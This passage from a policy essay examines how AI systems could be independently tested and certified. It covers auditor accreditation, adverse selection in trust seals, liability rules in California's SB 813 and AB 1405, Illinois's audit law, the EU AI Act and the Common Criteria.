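The quarterly retests could be much smaller than the original test. At $2 a trial, 3,000 trials cost $6,000 and have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate to one in 1,000. They would usually miss a rise to one in 20,000, which is also above the limit. The full $300,000 test is necessary only when the model changes, so the firm has a reason to keep the same model for as long as its developer supports it.

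The firm also needs a way to make urgent repairs. The certifier could let the firm install a security fix at once, provided it reports the fix the same day and has the affected parts retested within two weeks. Without such a clause, the firm would have to choose between keeping its certificate valid and fixing the agent promptly.

The certifier has reasons not to withdraw a certificate, because it would lose a client and might have to admit a mistake. Precise conditions make a breach harder for it to ignore. If the certificate becomes void when the agent gets a new tool, for example, anyone who knows about the tool can see that the certificate is no longer valid. An employee or customer who notices should be able to report it to the body that runs the register.

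### Who certifies the certifiers

In older industries, national accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States assess certifiers. These bodies follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and review each other's work. The system already covers ISO/IEC 42001, for which BSI has accreditation from British, American and Dutch bodies. AIUC-1 is outside this system because AIUC approves its own auditors. Some of those auditors, including BSI and Schellman, are accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. That accreditation is evidence that they can audit how a company manages AI, but not that AIUC's attack tests are good.

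Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI. To be accredited, individuals would need a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in specialities such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organisations would need enough qualified staff and a system for checking their own work. People without accreditation could still do narrow technical tasks on an audit, so that the field does not lose scarce experts. The programme could also train academic researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and would benefit from the extra income.

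A qualification shows what auditors know, but they may still do a poor job on a particular audit. The same proposal therefore calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine offenders and revoke accreditation. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. A government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than the government.

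AI companies, auditors or a government could unduly influence the overseer. Brundage and colleagues would give many of its board seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries, draw its funding from several sources and let more than one government appoint members. These protections would help, but the overseer would still need to recognise good work. It could use the planted flaws described in the previous section and accredit only testers who find a reasonable share of them.

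A more basic objection is that AI standards are too immature to certify against. An accreditation body can confirm that an auditor applies a standard correctly, but that helps little if a dangerous system can meet the standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough. They also warn that standards usually take years to update while AI changes within months, and that companies will aim for whatever a standard measures. AIUC addresses the slow updates by revising its standard quarterly, but as a result two AIUC-1 certificates issued six months apart may involve different requirements.

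The objection is weak for claims that a tester can already check, such as whether an agent obeys a payment limit, keeps customers' data separate or resists a list of known attacks. There is little reason to wait for better science before certifying those. The objection is strong for claims about whether a frontier model would deceive its developers or give real help to someone making a biological weapon, because there is no agreed test for either. For such risks, a signed report that sets out the evidence and the doubts is less misleading than a certificate, which readers will take to mean that the question is settled.

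## Who recognises a certificate, and what it is worth

A firm recovers the cost of thorough testing only if others reward it for holding a certificate, and reward a thorough certificate more than a light one. Suppose the payments firm from the earlier examples can buy a thorough certificate for $350,000, mostly to cover the 150,000 trials, or a light one for $50,000. If either certificate brings in contracts worth $400,000 in profit, the firm gains $50,000 from the thorough one and $350,000 from the light one. It will choose the thorough certificate only if customers, insurers, courts and governments together make it worth at least $300,000 more than the light one.

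### Customers, public buyers and insurers

A large customer can create that difference by writing the test into its contract. If the contract requires only a certified agent, the payments firm can show the light certificate. If it requires 150,000 clean, independent trials and 40 days of attacks by experts, the firm needs the thorough one. A small customer is unlikely to know which numbers to require, but it could copy the clause from a larger one.

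A government buys for hundreds of offices, so it can pay a few experts to write one demanding clause and use it everywhere. It can also create demand for evaluations where there was little. From July 2002, US policy required federal agencies to choose evaluated products when buying commercial security software for national security systems, so vendors who wanted those sales had to pay for evaluations. But if a purchasing rule requires only a certificate, vendors have an incentive to get the cheapest one that qualifies.

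California has not used its purchasing power in this way. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), suggested that the trust of customers and government procurement officers might be enough reward for getting certified. The law that eventually passed does not direct state agencies to prefer certified systems.

Insurers can reward testing through their premiums. If the untested payments agent causes expected losses of $1 million a year, and the firm repairs every flaw its tester finds, a thorough test that finds nine flaws in ten leaves about $100,000 of expected losses. A light test that finds two in ten leaves $800,000. An insurer covering those losses could charge $700,000 less after the thorough test than after the light one, which is more than the extra cost of the certificate. But the insurer would have to know which certificates came from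 thorough tests, because if it gave the same discount for any certificate, it would lose money on the lightly tested agents.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Most consumers see only a seal, and a seal can be worse than no information. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and, for a fee, let sites that met its requirements display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2006) checked whether those sites were safer than others.

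He compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor downloaded the software each site offered and checked it for unwanted extras. It also gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. Across roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A visitor who chose a site for its seal therefore more than doubled the risk of picking an untrustworthy one.

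Adverse selection happens when an offer appeals most to the people its maker least wants to attract, and the maker can't tell them apart from the rest. Suppose a seal costs $10,000, payable even if the applicant fails. A well-known, careful firm would gain only $8,000 in sales from the seal because its customers already trust it, so it doesn't apply. An unknown, careless firm would gain $15,000. If the certifier is lenient and passes 80% of careless firms, the careless firm can expect $12,000 in extra sales, so it applies. If the certifier is thorough and passes only 10% of them, the expected gain falls to $1,500 and the careless firm stays away. The seal then becomes a better sign of quality, which gives careful firms more reason to want it.

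Edelman's measure does not match what TRUSTe certified. A site could follow its published privacy policy and still send a lot of junk mail, if the policy allowed it. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were also more likely to be complex commercial sites, which have more ways to misbehave, but they were still less trustworthy when Edelman compared only sites of that kind. He found that holders of a stricter seal, from the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. This suggests that adverse selection results more from lax standards than from certification being voluntary.

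In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly client reviews it had promised to do between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review, which is probably less than the reviews would have cost.

A buyer who sees a voluntary AI seal, such as AIUC-1, should ask how many applicants fail and how many certificates the certifier has withdrawn. If the certifier has never refused anyone, its clients may still be excellent, but buyers can't tell that from the seal.

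### Whether a certificate should protect a firm in court

Courts could make certificates much more valuable by letting certified firms avoid paying damages. Senator Jerry McNerney proposed this in California's SB 813, a bill to have the state approve private certifiers of AI. The March 2025 version made certification an affirmative defence to claims for injury and property damage, so a defendant who proved it was certified would have won the case unless it had acted intentionally.

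The Judiciary Committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in the certified software of its self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer. The analysis adds that such a rule would reward companies for not looking for problems, because it is hard to prove that a company that never looked intended harm. Certifiers competing for clients would also be tempted to lower their standards.

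Supporters of the bill wanted to give companies a reason to submit to outside experts, who could update standards faster than a government agency. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that the bill would encourage companies to meet up-to-date requirements for finding and reducing risks. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers, so it had an interest in the demand that legal protection would create.

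The payments firm's choice shows how the two effects interact. Suppose the firm's customers bear the $1 million of expected losses and can recover all of it in court. The table adds the price of each certificate to the damages the firm would expect to pay.

| Rule for lawsuits | Cost with the light certificate | Cost with the thorough certificate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $850,000 | $450,000 |
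| Either certificate blocks half of all claims | $450,000 | $400,000 |
| Either certificate blocks all claims | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| The light certificate blocks 10% of claims and the thorough one 60% | $770,000 | $390,000 |

Without protection, the firm buys the thorough certificate because it reduces the damages. With complete protection, it buys the light one, and customers bear $800,000 of uncompensated losses. In this example, the firm switches to the light certificate once protection blocks more than about 57% of claims. The incentive to buy the thorough certificate weakens less when courts give more protection to firms that tested thoroughly, as in the last row.

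Protection from liability can lead firms to buy a test when they would otherwise buy none. A smaller firm that expects to pay $60,000 a year in damages would not buy the $50,000 light certificate just to reduce those damages by $12,000. If the certificate blocked every claim, the firm would buy it and save $10,000. Expected harm would fall to $48,000, but the victims would bear all of it. A legislature would have to value the extra testing highly to accept that.

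One precedent for legal protection comes from medical devices. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a device blocks many lawsuits under state law. In that case, a government agency had reviewed the evidence for the device, but SB 813 would have given similar protection to firms certified by a private body that they could choose and pay.

After the committee's criticism, McNerney weakened the protection in the next version of SB 813 to a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would assume that the developer of a certified system had been careful until someone produced evidence to the contrary. According to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill to have a state commission approve certifiers.

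### The laws California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. Neither law requires a company to buy a test.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs), but sets no date for approving the first one. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods and how it manages conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

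Under SB 813, a company may choose the independent verification organization (IVO) that tests it and pay it reasonable market rates. The bill forbids fees that depend on the result, which credit rating agencies once charged. But the IVO still has an incentive to please the company so that it is hired again the next year.

In court, an audit done to one of the standards identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for in 2025, when they argued that courts could already take good standards into account. A thorough audit should help a defendant more than a light one, as in the last row of the table above, if the judge or jury can tell them apart. Opposing lawyers will have a reason to hire experts who can tell the difference.

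SB 813's definition of an audit also changed before the bill was enacted. The version in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* included checks of whether an AI system itself complied with the law, and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. IVOs must still be able to assess a model's risks, but an audit can meet the definition even if no one tries to make the model fail.

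*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the same agency to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out these compliance audits in the state. To register, an auditor must describe its services, standards and methods, but it does not have to pass an examination or find flaws planted as a test. The registry must state that California does not endorse the auditors it lists.

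The rules for registered auditors are more demanding. They may not audit work that they helped to design or run, so a firm that prepared a client's safeguards would not be allowed to check them. They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An early draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only stops them from seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer soon after it ends.

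Each report must list what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, and its employees can report misconduct to the state. These duties would give a checker much of what it needs to recognise nominal testing. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the audited company, and the agency may investigate complaints but does not have to inspect a sample of audits. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of some of the law's requirements.

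### Illinois requires an annual audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law made Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification.

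The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if they have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. As in California, the developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The act does not make clear whether a large consulting contract between the auditor and the developer counts as a financial interest.

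The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers and protects its models from theft. The developer writes the framework, so if the developer commits to three days of outside testing, an auditor who confirms that the three days took place can report full compliance.

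Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. Their report must describe their methods, their conflicts of interest and any serious departures from the act. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the state. Passing the audit does not give the developer a licence, and its other legal duties still apply. Injured people cannot sue under the act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

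A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The lower of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost less than $1 million, so the penalty is large enough to make a developer buy an audit of that kind. It would not make the developer choose a deeper audit, because the act specifies no assurance level and nobody is assigned to repeat a sample of the audits. Publication may be a stronger incentive, because customers and journalists can compare auditors' methods where developers have not redacted them.

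A developer can also comply with Illinois law by following equivalent federal rules, if the state designates any. Those rules would have to require outside audits at least as strict in substance as the state's, so Congress could replace up to 50 state audits with one national audit, and developers would still have to be audited.

### The European Union's two systems

The EU's AI Act treats high-risk uses of AI separately from general-purpose models. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and controlling critical infrastructure. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, security and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

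For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features may need to be assessed by a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has approved, but the provider can still assess the system itself if it has followed the EU's harmonised standards in full. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body.

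A provider that passes the assessment can put the CE mark on its system and sell it throughout the EU. The mark is worth much more than a voluntary seal because the provider cannot legally sell without it. Certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, though providers and regulators may disagree about which changes are substantial.

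The CE mark has the same weakness as other schemes in which the seller picks the assessor. In the best-known failure, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the company's quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants themselves, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. Two months later, the EU adopted a regulation that requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers.

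The act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must test such a model, including with adversarial tests. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified, independent evaluators of their choice, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

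Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies, but not a certificate. A developer that refuses to sign must persuade the European Commission by other means. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €500 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million, many times the first penalty in Illinois. The threat of a second test by the Commission's experts is the EU's best protection against superficial testing, but how well it works depends on whether the Commission uses this power.

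| Rule | Who must be tested | Who may test | What a pass gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Nobody | An approved IVO, which the company may choose and pay | Evidence that a court will consider |
| California's AB 1405 | Nobody, unless another law requires an audit | A registered auditor, from 2029 | A signed report without state endorsement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer | A published report, but no approval of the model |
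| EU rules for high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses and of AI in some regulated products | The provider itself or a notified body | The CE mark and access to the EU market |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risks | The developer and independent evaluators it chooses | A recognised way to show compliance |

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

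Because the accord leaves the tester's job undefined, a company could keep its promise by ordering a four-day test of one model or a year-long audit of the whole business. Without a common standard, customers cannot compare the results. A failed test also has no stated consequence. The companies could supply these details themselves by publishing their contracts with testers, including what access the testers get, how many days they work and whether they may publish.

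The accord may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, as it did with TRUSTe. It might target a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never ordered one, but the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to prove that the company broke it. The accord is unlikely to satisfy Illinois, which accepts federal rules only if they require equivalent audits.

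### The Common Criteria and recognition between countries

When countries recognise each other's certificates, a developer doesn't have to pay for the same test in each one. If three countries each required the hypothetical $1.6 million frontier test from an earlier section, a developer selling in all three would pay $4.8 million without recognition and $1.6 million with it. But recognition also makes every country depend on the weakest certifier. Suppose a thorough tester misses a flawed model 10% of the time. If the model has to pass three such testers, and their misses are independent, it gets past all of them 0.1% of the time. With recognition, the developer can take the model to the most lenient of the three countries, and if the tester there catches only 20% of flaws, the model gets into all three markets 80% of the time.

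Governments certify the security of computer products under an international standard called the Common Criteria. A vendor writes a document called a security target, which states what its product protects and against whom. It then pays a licensed laboratory to check the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

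| Level | What the evaluation adds |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | A check that the product works as its documents describe |
| EAL2 | A review of the basic design and a search for simple weaknesses |
| EAL3 | Checks on how the vendor develops and tests the product |
| EAL4 | A detailed design review that includes source code |
| EAL5 and EAL6 | More structured descriptions of the design and tests against stronger attackers |
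| EAL7 | A formal, mathematical treatment of the design |

In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that an EAL2 evaluation cost roughly $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. An EAL4 evaluation could cost several hundred thousand dollars and take up to two years. Much of the extra money paid for documents describing the design, so a higher level did not necessarily mean that anyone had spent more time attacking the product.

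A high level also means little if the security target assumes weak attackers. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against requirements meant for cooperative users and casual intrusion attempts. Microsoft continued to fix serious flaws in it afterwards. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who connected the system to the internet faced attackers the evaluation did not cover. An AI certificate could mislead in the same way if it covered only customers who ask honest questions.

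*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines why certified security products, particularly in banking, turned out to be insecure. A vendor that picks and pays its laboratory has a reason to look for a lenient one, and the banks that buy certified equipment may not bear the losses when it fails. In 2008, Murdoch, Anderson and Saar Drimer showed that a bent paper clip, pushed through a hole in a widely used card terminal, could tap the wire carrying customers' PINs. The British banks' trade association had described such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but the national certification body had not certified them, and the evaluation reports were secret. A public register would have let shopkeepers check the claim.

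Under an arrangement that began in 1998, member countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 they have accepted them only up to EAL2, unless the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which is a shared list of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as firewalls. Vendors had been writing their own security targets, and laboratories in different countries could interpret the same level differently. The members wanted evaluations that another laboratory could repeat with the same result, at a reasonable cost. Some European countries still recognise higher levels among themselves for smart cards and similar devices, where a small group of laboratories knows the attacks well.

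Countries could soon accept each other's AI tests when a second laboratory can rerun them, such as tests of whether a payments agent obeys its spending limit. A test in which an expert tries and fails to break a frontier model's biological safeguards is much harder to repeat, so a government asked to accept the result would need to know who the expert was, how long the work took and what access the developer allowed. It could ask to see the records, plant flaws in a few of the laboratory's jobs to check whether they are found, or send its own team to repeat some of the work. The AI Act already lets the EU accept assessment bodies from other countries, but only if those countries have signed an agreement with it.
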